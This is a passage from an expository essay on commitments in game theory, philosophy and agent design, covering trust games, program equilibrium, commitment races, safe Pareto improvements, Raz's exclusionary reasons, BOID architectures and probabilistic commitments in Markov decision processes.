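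| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 0 | 0 |
| A invests and B shares | 2 | 2 |
| A invests and B keeps | -1 | 3 |

If A invests and B is free to choose, B earns 3 by keeping and 2 by sharing, so B will keep if it cares only about its own payoff. A can predict this, so A does not invest and both get 0. If B cannot keep, A invests and both get 2. B has given up the option with the highest payoff in the table, but that option was worth nothing to B because A would not have invested while B could keep.

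A doesn't need to be certain that B will share. If A thinks B will share with probability p, investing is worth 2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1 on average, which is positive when p is above one third. But a statement of good intentions from B may not raise p above one third, since a B that planned to keep the money would say the same thing. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, meaning that making them doesn't directly change the payoffs and nothing enforces them.

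A commitment device removes an option or makes it less attractive, so that others can rely on a stated plan. For example, if B must pay a fine f for keeping, keeping is worth 3 - f, and B prefers to share only if f is greater than 1. With a fine of 0.5, B would still keep and earn 2.5, so A would stay out, as it would without the fine. With a fine of 1.5, B shares and never pays it. If a court catches only half of all offenders, the fine must exceed 2 to deter a B that maximizes its average payoff.

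The prospect of future business can replace a fine. Suppose A and B play repeatedly, with probability d of another round after each one, and A never invests again once B keeps instead of sharing. B earns 3 by keeping at once and an expected 2/(1 - d) by always sharing, so B does better by sharing if d is above one third. Where there would otherwise be only one exchange, Schelling suggests dividing it into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, whoever gives second will be tempted to cheat. If they alternate small contributions instead, neither ever risks more than one instalment.

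B has lost autonomy in one of the three senses, because it has fewer open options. Its goals are the same, and it would still like to have 3. It used its right to decide when it gave up, in advance, the option of keeping the money.

### Why an unconditional promise can fail

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players are tempted to cheat, whereas only B is in the trust game. Each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

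| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, earning 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who are free to choose therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by cooperating.

Suppose A binds itself, visibly and irrevocably, to cooperate. B can then get 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, so it defects. A gets 0, less than if it had promised nothing. The promise removes A's temptation to defect but not B's. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that no unconditional commitment by one side leads to mutual cooperation in this game.

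A conditional promise does better. Suppose B moves first, and A has bound itself to cooperate if B cooperates and to defect otherwise. B then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The promise restrains A only when B has cooperated and A would like to defect and get 5. If B defects, A would want to defect anyway. Schelling describes a related game in which the player must bind itself in both cases, because punishing the other side would also be against its interests. He calls that commitment both a promise and a threat.

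Conditional promises are harder to make when both players move at once. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) point out in *A commitment folk theorem* that if both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their commitments, but if one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome fits. They give the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, which no pair of prices could honour.

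Zhu and colleagues avoid the circle by letting players commit to a joint plan. Each player first proposes an action for itself. After seeing both proposals, each decides whether to commit, and the plan binds them only if both do. Otherwise they play freely. If both have proposed cooperation, A can safely commit, because A gets 3 if B also commits and can still defect and get the usual 1 if B refuses. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. They also trained learning agents to propose and commit in several such dilemmas, and these agents generally earned more than agents trained with existing methods.

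### Programs that read each other

Another way out of the circle is to make each player's commitment depend on the other player's commitment instead of the other player's action. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, does this with computer programs. Each player submits a program that will choose on its behalf, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

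If A and B both submit this program, each copy compares the two texts and cooperates because they are identical, so both players get 3. If B submits anything else, the texts will differ, so A's program will defect and B will get at most 1. The same reasoning applies to A, so neither player gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. There is no circularity, because comparing two texts doesn't require predicting what either program will do.

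Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If A submits a program that always defects, B can do no better than submit one too. Readable programs therefore make cooperation possible for selfish players but don't guarantee it.

The comparison also fails if B's programmer adds a space or renames a variable. A's program will then defect, even though B's program would behave in the same way. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. If the statement that both FairBots cooperate were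 provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The FairBots can prove that conditional, so they can prove that they both cooperate, and they do.

FairBot can recognise partners whose code differs from its own, but no method can work out what every possible program will do. Lin and colleagues therefore have language models read the opponent's code and write a program in response. Their method worked in several simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents forage for food together. But a language model's reading of code is approximate, so it doesn't give the certainty of a proof. Researchers have also tried contracts between language-model agents, described in a later section.

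### How much conditional commitments can achieve

For any two-player game with finitely many actions, Kalai and colleagues construct a set of conditional commitment devices under which every *feasible* and *individually rational* pair of average payoffs occurs at some equilibrium. A pair is feasible if the players could reach it by some lottery over the game's outcomes. It is individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure when the other tries to hold its payoff down, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma above.

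The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Each device chooses an action by looking at the other player's device, and must give a definite answer to every device it might face.
- Using a device is voluntary. A player may simply choose an action, and the other player's device cannot react to which action that is.
- Both players know the game and its payoffs, and the devices can read each other correctly.
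- Players may choose their devices at random.

In the construction, each player submits a joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to run the lottery in the plan. Neither player can bias the lottery, because the result is random as long as one of the numbers is truly random. If the plans differ, each player carries out its fallback action, which is chosen to hold the other player to its minimum payoff, so neither gains by proposing a different plan.

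Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs, but his players randomise separately, so they cannot achieve some joint lotteries. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs and leave open whether similar devices would be natural in practice.

Their theorem covers bad deals as well as good ones. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lottery with equal chances of (5, 0) and (3, 3) gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. Since both exceed 1, some pair of commitments supports this deal too. B would prefer 3 each, but the theorem doesn't specify which deal the players should choose. Kalai and colleagues think that talking beforehand will often be enough for people to sign the same contract. This is plausible when both players want the same deal, but less so when each deal favours one of them.

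### What makes a commitment credible

In all these examples, the other side can observe the commitment. If A cannot tell whether B faces a fine, the fine gives A no reason to invest. Schelling calls a commitment that the other side doesn't see or understand a "needless surrender of flexibility". It may also be hard to tell whether the debtor has kept the commitment. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot can't check how the voter voted, so Schelling suggests that the buyer may have to make payment conditional on the chosen candidate winning.

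Observing a program's commitment means knowing which code will run. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders what code is running inside them. Such proof addresses a weakness of program equilibrium, since showing someone your code is of little use if you can change it afterwards. The protection is imperfect, as researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by studying its timing and memory use.

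A credible commitment also cannot be quietly undone. The house buyer's bet is weak in this respect because the seller can find the third party and offer a small sum to call off the bet, threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. Schelling concludes that such a bet works best if the third party is hard to reach. A creditor's power to release a debtor from a promise is harmless, because the creditor is the one relying on the promise. The danger is that the debtor might get out of it without the creditor's knowledge or consent.

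Finally, the agent must make the commitment before the other side chooses. If B arranges a fine after A has stayed out, B has already lost the sale. Schelling observes that someone who wants to avoid a threat should also be unreachable or visibly stubborn before the opponent commits to it. Being out of town when the message arrives does no good, because the opponent is already committed.

### Threats, races and being locked in

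The ability to bind oneself is just as useful for threats. A driver who threatens to ram any car that won't give way has no reason to do so once the other driver has refused, so the threat works only if the driver making it has somehow arranged to have no choice. A successful threat also requires less of the agent than a successful promise, because a driver whose threat works never has to ram anyone, while B still has to share.

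Schelling's analysis weakens Singh's reply that an unwilling creditor can release the debtor from a threat, because people who make serious threats make sure their victims cannot release them. An agent may be safer if it cannot make certain commitments. For example, a voter who cannot prove how they voted cannot sell their vote, but nobody can bully them into voting a particular way.

Commitments can also conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which both drivers get 3 if both swerve and -9 if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The first driver to visibly commit to daring gets 5, because the other's best response is to swerve.

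Both drivers therefore want to commit first. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. When two people there bargain face to face, whoever says the words first wins. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives, and then no deal is possible. Suppose a driver in Chicken doesn't know whether the other has already committed to daring, and expects the other to swerve if it hasn't. If the probability that the other has committed is p, the average payoff is 5 - 14p for daring and 3 - 2p for swerving. Committing to dare is better only if p is below one in six, so a driver should be less willing to commit if it believes the other is eager to do so.

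In an example from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource, and each learns of the other's demand only after making its own. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that agents that choose entirely by expected consequences are especially prone to such races to commit first. Because such an agent ignores how its options came about, it will respond to a fixed demand for 60% by accepting 40% if that is better than fighting, which rewards whoever committed first. An agent known to refuse offers made in this way would remove the reward, but it would have to fight whenever the other side didn't know about its policy.

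A commitment that was sensible when made can later become harmful. Suppose a flood closes the road after A has invested, so that sharing would now give B -4. If B has no option to keep, it must take the loss, but if keeping carries a fine of 1.5, B can pay the fine and still come out ahead. The fine is therefore safer for B, and it gives A the same assurance as long as the road is open. Paying to leave a contract also has drawbacks for A, which a later section covers.

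### Agreeing to make conflict cheaper

Bargainers who cannot agree on a fair deal may still agree to reduce the harm if bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops this idea. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It is *safe* if the players can be sure of this without predicting how they would otherwise have fared.

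In one thought experiment, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, have an oil-rich desert between them. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. Sending an army is better whatever the other side does, so both representatives will send one. If both also demand the desert, there is a war.

Each country can instead give its representative new instructions, on condition that the other country does the same. The representatives may not use armies, but they must treat an unarmed clash as if it were as bad as war. This table shows what the countries themselves receive, with Aliceland's payoff first.

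| Who demands the desert | With armies | Under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | -3, -3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

From the representatives' point of view, the new game has the same payoffs as the old one, so they should play it the same way. If the old game would have led to war, the new one leads to a harmless clash, and every other outcome is unchanged. Neither country needs to know how likely war was. This reasoning relies on the assumptions that representatives never choose an action that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

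A safe improvement avoids a difficulty with the theorem of Kalai and colleagues. In Chicken, each driver may expect to dare while the other swerves, and would then refuse to let a coin toss decide who swerves. A safe improvement leaves both drivers' expectations unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players play Chicken on paper and commit to carrying out the actions assigned to each result. In their example, one player can also concede, which gives the other player 8 and the conceding player 0. Combining this action with side payments turns every payoff v in Chicken into 0.5v + 2.5. Each player then gets -2 instead of -9 in a crash, while the winner still gets 5 and the loser gets 3 instead of 1. In randomly generated games, such improvements were considerably more common when side payments were allowed.

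Agents may still refuse to take part in a safe improvement. DiGiovanni, whose agenda sets out research plans at the Center on Long-Term Risk, notes that a bargainer may demand more once it knows that conflict will do less damage, just as an insured driver may take more risks. The other side would then have reason to stay out. The two may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which brings back the original bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives conditions under which agents would each choose to take part. According to DiGiovanni, one condition is that an agent can check what the other side would have done if the agent had committed differently, which is a demanding requirement. An agent that has already locked in a crude demand may also have lost the chance to join. Safe improvements are a good way to address the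 danger that incompatible commitments will end in disaster, but agents have to adopt them early, and those rushing to commit first may not stop to consider them.

### An AI that cannot defect

People could also use an AI agent that lacks certain options as a commitment device. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a population whose members meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Each person chooses between an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect, and a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate. The two people see each other's choice of AI before they act.

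A moral AI amounts to an unconditional promise to cooperate, which failed above against a selfish opponent. It can work in this model because some people are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation. Ao and Wu's illustration uses the same material payoffs as above and sets this satisfaction at 3, so a conditional cooperator values mutual cooperation at 6 and prefers it to cheating, which is worth 5. Everyone else is selfish, and nobody can see which type another person is.

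Without moral AI, a conditional cooperator will cooperate only if the other person is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1. But when a conditional cooperator meets someone using a moral AI, they know that the other person will cooperate, so they cooperate too.

Suppose a share x of the population are conditional cooperators and nobody has adopted moral AI yet. A conditional cooperator who adopts it gains 5 when they meet another conditional cooperator, because mutual cooperation worth 6 replaces mutual defection worth 1. When they meet a selfish person, they lose 1, because they get 0 instead of 1. Adopting is therefore worthwhile if 5x is greater than 1 - x, that is, if x is above one sixth. In the basic model, selfish people never adopt it, because they would lose the chance to exploit others.

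If one third of the population are conditional cooperators, Ao and Wu's formula implies that 60% of them adopt the moral AI. The other 40% do equally well without it, because they can cooperate with its users and defend themselves against everyone else. Leaving out the extra satisfaction, conditional cooperators now average 1.16 and selfish people average 1.8. Both groups earn more than the 1 they would have earned without moral AI, but selfish people gain more because they can take 5 from every moral AI user they meet.

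Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher material payoffs becomes more common over time. The share of selfish people therefore grows, and conditional cooperators meet fewer of their own kind. As the share of conditional cooperators falls towards one sixth, fewer of them find moral AI worth using, until demand for it disappears and everyone defects again. Without moral AI, the two types would have earned the same and the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at one third.

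Ao and Wu contrast their model with Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that AI systems with fewer constraints may have a competitive advantage because they keep profitable options open. In the model, moral AI attracts users because it is constrained, and it loses them only because its use changes the population. If people can see each other's AI only some of the time, commitment is less useful, so adoption stops sooner and more conditional cooperators remain. If the constraint occasionally fails, users still benefit from being trusted and can sometimes defect, so they keep using moral AI for longer and the share of conditional cooperators falls further.

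The prediction depends heavily on how people's preferences change. A few bad deals made through software may not make anyone selfish, and the model leaves out reputation, which would discourage people from exploiting others. The model also forces people to deal with whomever they meet. When Ao and Wu let people refuse, they find an equilibrium in which everyone, including the selfish, uses moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Everyone then earns 3, and selfish people have no advantage. Other equilibria still favour the selfish, so a right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome. But it lets users of moral AI make their cooperation conditional, unlike the simple promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

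## How does a commitment weigh in an agent's later decisions?

A commitment affects an agent's later decisions only if the agent accepts it and gives it some place among its other reasons. Philosophers and designers of agents disagree about what that place should be, and the choice matters most when a better offer or an emergency comes up.

### Taking on someone else's goal

Castelfranchi argued that to respond to requests without losing its autonomy, an agent must control both its beliefs and its goals, so that any outside influence has to pass a "double filter". Suppose a buyer asks a seller to deliver a parcel by Friday. The seller first judges whether to believe that the buyer wants the parcel and will pay for it, using tests that include relevance and credibility. It then adopts the buyer's goal only if doing so helps it get something it already wants, such as income or the buyer's goodwill.

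The buyer can therefore influence the seller's goals only indirectly, by changing what the seller believes it would gain from delivering, for example by offering money. But no offer can make the seller believe the road is open, because agents do not adopt beliefs to gain a promised reward or avoid a threatened harm. Castelfranchi calls this principle the "Pascal law".

These filters do not protect an agent from bad judgement. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post summarising a book by Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi, points out that agents can be wrong about their own interests, and that one agent can lead another to adopt a goal that doesn't serve the second agent's interests. For example, a seller who trusts a fraudulent buyer has used both filters and still loses the parcel.

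A seller who takes on a delivery only to earn the price has a goal but not yet a commitment. Once the buyer has paid, or somebody else offers more, the seller no longer has a reason to keep that goal. A commitment must still give the seller some reason to deliver.

### From obligation to action

Conte and Castelfranchi described several strategies for getting from an obligation to an action, which Traum and Allen, in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing*, report as follows:

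- The agent automatically does whatever it has an obligation to do.
- The agent adopts every obligation as a goal.
- The agent adopts an obligation as a goal only when fulfilling it leads to a state that the agent desires.

Under the automatic strategy, the seller has nothing left to decide after Monday. If the seller instead adopts every obligation as a goal, it must still weigh delivery against its other goals and may choose one of them. Under the selective strategy, the seller in effect applies Castelfranchi's goal filter again on Friday, so the buyer can rely on little more than the seller's current intention.

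Traum and Allen took a middle approach in TRAINS, a program that helped users plan rail shipments through conversation. They argued that people answer a stranger who asks for the time, even though they share no plan with the stranger and may not care about the stranger's goals, because the question creates an obligation to respond. Their program repeatedly updates its beliefs and then deals with any obligations. If it has none, it carries out its intentions, and it deliberates about its goals only when it has no intentions it can act on.

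An obligation has limited power even though it comes first in the loop. A request obliges the program to accept or refuse, but not to comply. Traum and Allen compare this to politicians at press conferences, who owe reporters a response and plan one that reveals nothing. A promise creates a stronger obligation, to achieve what was promised. An agent may still violate that obligation when it conflicts with the agent's own goals, but others can then hold the agent accountable. Traum and Allen call the choice between goals and obligations a "complex tradeoff" and give no formula for it.

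### Four ways to count a promise

Suppose that on Thursday another customer offers the seller a job that would take up the van all Friday. Keeping the promise is worth 6 to the seller and the new job is worth 9, so the seller would take the job if there were no promise.

The seller might treat the promise as an *expected penalty*. If the marketplace fines sellers 4 for breaking a promise and catches half of those who do, the seller expects to lose 2 by leaving. The rival job is then worth 7, which is still more than 6, so the seller leaves. It would stay only if the rival offered less than 8. If the marketplace stopped checking, the promise would not affect the seller's choice.

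The seller might instead give the promise a *weight* of its own. A weight of 5 raises the value of keeping the promise to 11, so the seller turns down an offer of 9 and would leave only for one above 11. The arithmetic is the same as for a penalty of 5, because adding 5 to one side has the same effect as subtracting it from the other. But the weight does not depend on anyone else, so it still counts when the seller is sure that nobody will find out.

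An *exclusionary reason* is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however strong they are. If the promise excludes better pay, the seller stays whether the rival offers 9 or 900. But suppose a neighbour urgently needs a lift to hospital on Friday, and giving it is worth 20 on the same scale. The promise does not exclude reasons of that kind, so the seller weighs the lift against keeping the promise. If the promise again adds 5 to the original 6, keeping it is worth only 11, and the seller drives the neighbour to hospital.

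With a *hard constraint*, the seller first rules out every plan that fails to deliver the parcel, then compares the rest. It delivers even while the neighbour is waiting for help. Designers can build such constraints into a system, which is called regimentation and is discussed in a later section. They then need a rule for what the seller does if a flood closes the road, since no permitted plan would remain.

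| How the promise counts | A rival offers 9 | A rival offers 20 | An emergency worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty of 2 | Leaves (7 against 6) | Leaves (18 against 6) | Leaves (18 against 6) |
| Weight of 5 | Stays (9 against 11) | Leaves (20 against 11) | Leaves (20 against 11) |
| Exclusionary reason | Stays (pay excluded) | Stays (pay excluded) | Leaves (20 against 11) |
| Hard constraint | Stays | Stays | Stays |

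When a commitment acts as a penalty or a weight, only the size of the competing reason matters, so money worth 20 and an emergency worth 20 have the same effect. An agent that uses exclusion must also check what kind of reason it is.

### What a promise excludes

Raz introduced exclusionary reasons in the 1970s. He called an ordinary reason for or against an action a first-order reason. An exclusionary reason is second-order, because it concerns which first-order reasons an agent may act on. On his account, a promise provides a *protected reason*, which combines a first-order reason to do what one promised with an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the reasons against doing it.

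Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for lunch. Being a bit tired or being invited to a neighbour's brunch is a good reason not to go, but neither should be one's reason for breaking the promise. An elderly relative's urgent need for help, however, may defeat the promise. Heuer thinks the account explains how even a trivial promise differs from an ordinary reason, and why obligations seem to restrict our freedom even though other reasons can defeat them.

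Raz gives the example of Colin, who promises his wife that he will make all decisions about their son's education in the son's interests alone. *Promises as protected reasons* (Faggion, 2025) uses the example to show which considerations such a promise excludes. Colin might have to give up writing a book to keep a job that pays for a better school, however much the book matters to him. But he can't justify kidnapping someone for ransom to pay the fees by saying he had promised to disregard everything except his son's education. Raz held that a promise cannot exclude considerations of justice.

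Colin's case is unusual because he explicitly promised to disregard certain reasons. A seller who promises a parcel mentions no reasons, so we need another way to tell which reasons the promise excludes. Raz said little about this, mainly that obligations exclude reasons that depend on the agent's inclinations or preferences. Heuer doubts that this works for every obligation. For example, a bus driver should not stop outside a passenger's house if there is no bus stop there, and the reason excluded in this case is the passenger's interest, not the driver's.

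For promises, Heuer and Faggion both explain the exclusion by how it benefits the promisee. Heuer notes that people are easier to predict when they act on fewer kinds of reason, especially if the excluded reasons are personal ones that others would find hard to guess. If offers of other work can't count, the buyer doesn't need to know which ones the seller might get by Friday. Faggion argues that a promise gives normative assurance, which is backed by an obligation, and that it would give little assurance if the promisor could break it whenever some personal benefit seemed large enough.

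Faggion therefore separates the *scope* of a promise, meaning the set of reasons it excludes, from its *strength*. A promise takes priority over any reason within its scope, however weak the promise is. It must be weighed against reasons outside its scope like any other reason, and the result depends on how much the promisee needs the action, whether they have already relied on the promise, and whether compensation is possible. In the seller's case, the 5 is the promise's strength and does not enter the comparison with the rival's pay.

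Heuer and Faggion disagree about a seller who delivers on time only because the drive is pleasant. Heuer holds that the seller has kept the promise, because a promise excludes only reasons for breaking it. Faggion holds that promisors who act for some other reason have not fulfilled their promise, since the point of a promise is to supply a motive when others are missing. Heuer's view is more plausible for commitments of the kind Singh defined, where the seller owes the buyer a state of affairs, because a buyer whose parcel has arrived on time has no grounds for complaint.

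### Can an agent disregard a reason it can see?

The main objection to exclusionary reasons is that they require an agent to ignore something it knows to be relevant. The rival's 9 is still more than 6, and a promise doesn't make the money worth less. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who debated the matter with Raz from the 1980s onwards, argues in *Requiem for a Concept* (2023) that valid reasons "always count for what they count for".

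Raz replied in part that exclusion doesn't change the agent's view of the facts. The seller may think about the rival's offer as long as it doesn't break the promise because of the offer. The offer also remains a good reason, and turning it down is a real loss. Heuer illustrates this with a parent who has made a promise like Colin's. The parent has reason to regret the fees and the long journey if the best school turns out to be expensive and far away, and to feel lucky if it is cheap and nearby. Neither reaction would make sense if the promise had cancelled the parent's own interests.

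An exclusionary reason also excludes only some reasons, so a promisor never has to ignore everything that counts against keeping the promise. Considerations of justice still count, and Raz allowed that even the promisor's own welfare can sometimes defeat a promise. On this view, a seller who leaves the neighbour without help has misunderstood what the promise excluded.

Moore thinks Raz was wrong to make exclusion a matter of motives, because people who receive promises typically care whether the promisor does the thing, not why. The philosopher Ezequiel Monti devised a case, discussed by Heuer, that shows how awkward the emphasis on motives can be. David has promised to go out to dinner with a friend but is exhausted. If every reason counted, he would do best to stay at home, but the promise excludes his tiredness as a reason. He stays at home because he believes an unreliable neighbour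 who says heavy snow is coming. He has not acted on an excluded reason, and he has done what the full balance of reasons favoured, yet he has plainly broken his promise without justification.

Heuer's solution is that David ought to do whatever the reasons that are *not* excluded favour. Since there is no snow, they favour dinner. She derives this from Raz's rule about motives, because agents who know their reasons, and know which ones they must not act on, can decide only on the others. She acknowledges that the rule about motives would be redundant if this new rule stood by itself. That may be an advantage for someone designing an agent, since a program can delete the excluded reasons from its list and weigh the rest without monitoring its own motives.

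Moore instead explains apparent exclusion by weight. He compares moral rules to a dam, an image Raz suggested while the two were teaching a seminar together. Someone below a dam doesn't see the water rising until it comes over the top, although every drop has added to the level. In the same way, reasons for breaking a rule may always count, and only seem not to because the rule usually outweighs them. The seller's dam is 11 high, so an offer of 9 counts but doesn't get over it.

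The two accounts give different answers when reasons of different kinds combine. Suppose the rival customer offers 9 and is also in difficulty, so that helping would be worth another 5 apart from the pay. An agent that uses weights adds these to get 14, which is more than 11, and leaves, while an agent that excludes pay compares only the 5 with 11 and stays. Anyone who thinks money should not decide this case has a reason to prefer Raz's account.

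Cases in which keeping a promise would require a very large sacrifice support Moore's view. Faggion asks whether Colin would have to sell a kidney to pay for the better school, if selling organs were legal and moral. She holds that a promise typically doesn't exclude every reason of self-interest, but that we must not settle which reasons it excludes simply by weighing them, or the promise would no longer provide assurance. She leaves open how else to settle this. If a promise excludes reasons based on small sacrifices but not huge ones, exclusion begins to look like a dam.

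### Ranking obligations in a program

Many designs for artificial agents rank types of motive instead of assigning them weights. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, a program keeps separate records of its beliefs, its desires, and its intentions, which are what it has already decided to do. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, argued that such a program should also represent its obligations and norms explicitly and separately from its goals.

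Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, gave obligations their own component, alongside beliefs, intentions and desires. Each component overrides those whose letters come after it. Of the 24 possible orders, they consider only the six that put beliefs first, since letting desires override beliefs would be wishful thinking. They call an agent *social* if its obligations override its desires, as in BOID, BODI and BIOD. An agent is *stable*, or "simple-minded", if its earlier intentions override both its obligations and its desires, as in BIOD and BIDO. More generally, Dastani and van der Torre (2002) say in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* that the way an agent resolves its conflicts determines its type.

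Each component contains if-then rules. The program starts with its observations and applies one rule at a time, adding each conclusion to a growing set. A rule applies only if its condition is already in the set and its conclusion doesn't contradict anything there. In one of the examples that Broersen and colleagues give, an agent intends to go to the cinema but has an obligation to visit its mother. Suppose that both are for Saturday, and that the agent believes each rules out the other. A BIOD agent would reason as follows:

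1. It observes that it is Saturday and puts this in the set. None of its belief rules applies yet.
2. Intentions come next. The rule "if it is Saturday, go to the cinema" applies, so the cinema goes into the set.
3. The agent returns to its beliefs, which now imply that it will not visit its mother. That goes into the set too.
4. The obligation rule "if it is Saturday, visit your mother" contradicts the set, so the agent can't apply it.
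5. No other rule applies, and the agent hands the set to a planning component, which arranges the trip to the cinema.

A BOID agent would reach the obligation at step 2, and visiting its mother would then rule out going to the cinema. The BIOD agent counts as social, yet it breaks this obligation because it has already made other plans. It would visit its mother only if something led it to reconsider those plans.

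If the seller were a social agent of this kind, and had not already decided to work for the rival, it would deliver the parcel however much the rival offered. Ranking obligations above desires therefore works much like an exclusionary reason that covers every desire. The neighbour's emergency would affect the seller's decision only if the designer had entered helping as an obligation, and the program would then need a rule for ranking that obligation against the promise. A flood would affect the decision without any such entry, because it changes the agent's beliefs. The seller would then plan something other than delivery, although Broersen and colleagues would still describe the broken promise as a violation.

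Settling each conflict as it arises can miss later consequences. Broersen and colleagues use an example from Dignum's work in which Al owes Bob a task that he can't combine with another. If Al decides not to do it, he must tell Bob. The duty to tell Bob doesn't exist until Al has decided, but it may be a good reason to do the task, because people will think Al unreliable if he lets Bob down without telling him. The full BOID architecture therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions before it selects one. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, extended this approach with a revised architecture that can anticipate future goals and deliberate about them.

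### What the agent can still decide

An agent that treats its promise as a penalty or a weight still has every option open on Friday and decides for itself which is best. That suits an agent that values its options, but it fits badly with Hart's view that the promise gave the decision to the buyer, because the seller still treats the decision as its own. The buyer can rely on delivery only until breaking the promise becomes worthwhile for the seller, at 8 with the penalty and 11 with the weight.

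Exclusion fits Hart's view better. The buyer, who can release the seller from the promise, decides whether better pay is a good enough reason to break it, while the seller still judges whether the neighbour's need is serious enough to come first. The seller could then cheat by calling a well-paid job an emergency, and the buyer usually can't inspect the seller's reasoning.

A hard constraint gives the buyer the most security, because it doesn't depend on the seller's judgement about what counts as an emergency. The seller can still choose the route and the time of day, which is roughly what Castelfranchi means by executive autonomy, but once it accepted the commitment on Monday, it could no longer decide whether to deliver.

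## How much freedom does a commitment take away?

A seller that treats its promise as a hard constraint loses only some of its freedom. In *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) provide a way to measure the loss by treating a promise as a limit on the plans an agent may follow. (This is Satinder Singh, who is unrelated to Munindar Singh, the author of the four-place definition.) Each plan has an expected reward, so we can measure the loss as the difference in expected reward between the best plan available without the promise and the best plan that keeps it.

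### A promise as a limit on plans

The account describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the states the agent can be in and the actions it can take. For each action in each state, the model gives a reward and the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The process runs for a fixed number of steps. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation it may meet. An unbound agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

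Actions can fail in such a model, as they do on real roads, so a seller usually can't guarantee that a parcel will arrive. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a probabilistic commitment with three parts, (Φ, T, p). Φ is the set of states the creditor wants, T is the time, and p is a probability. The debtor must follow a policy π that satisfies

Pr(S_T ∈ Φ, starting from s₀ and following π) ≥ p

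where s₀ is the starting state and S_T is the state at time T. If the seller promises arrival by Friday with probability 0.95, Φ contains every state in which the buyer has the parcel, and T is Friday evening. The number p stands in for a list of conditions that nobody could write out in full. A factory's delivery, for example, depends on its suppliers meeting their deadlines and its workers not going on strike.

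Before promising, the agent could follow any policy. Afterwards, it may follow any policy that satisfies the inequality, but no others. In *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, Durfee and Singh (2015) argue that a promise should concern the agent's actions, because the agent controls those, while outcomes depend partly on chance.

Xuan and Lesser (1999) had already modeled uncertain commitments by attaching probabilities to them, but Zhang and colleagues object that in this and similar work the probability only predicts what the agent's plan will bring about. An agent that changes its plan can issue a new forecast. In Zhang and colleagues' account, the agent must choose a plan that fits the probability it has promised. Owens draws a similar distinction between predicting and promising.

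Some promises are impossible to keep, which leaves the agent no policy to choose from. To find the highest probability with which an agent can keep a promise to be in Φ at time T, one replaces its rewards with a reward of 1 for being in Φ at T and 0 for everything else, then finds the best policy. That probability is zero for the chatbots that Tang and colleagues studied, which promise reminders they cannot send.

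### The cost in a world with two states

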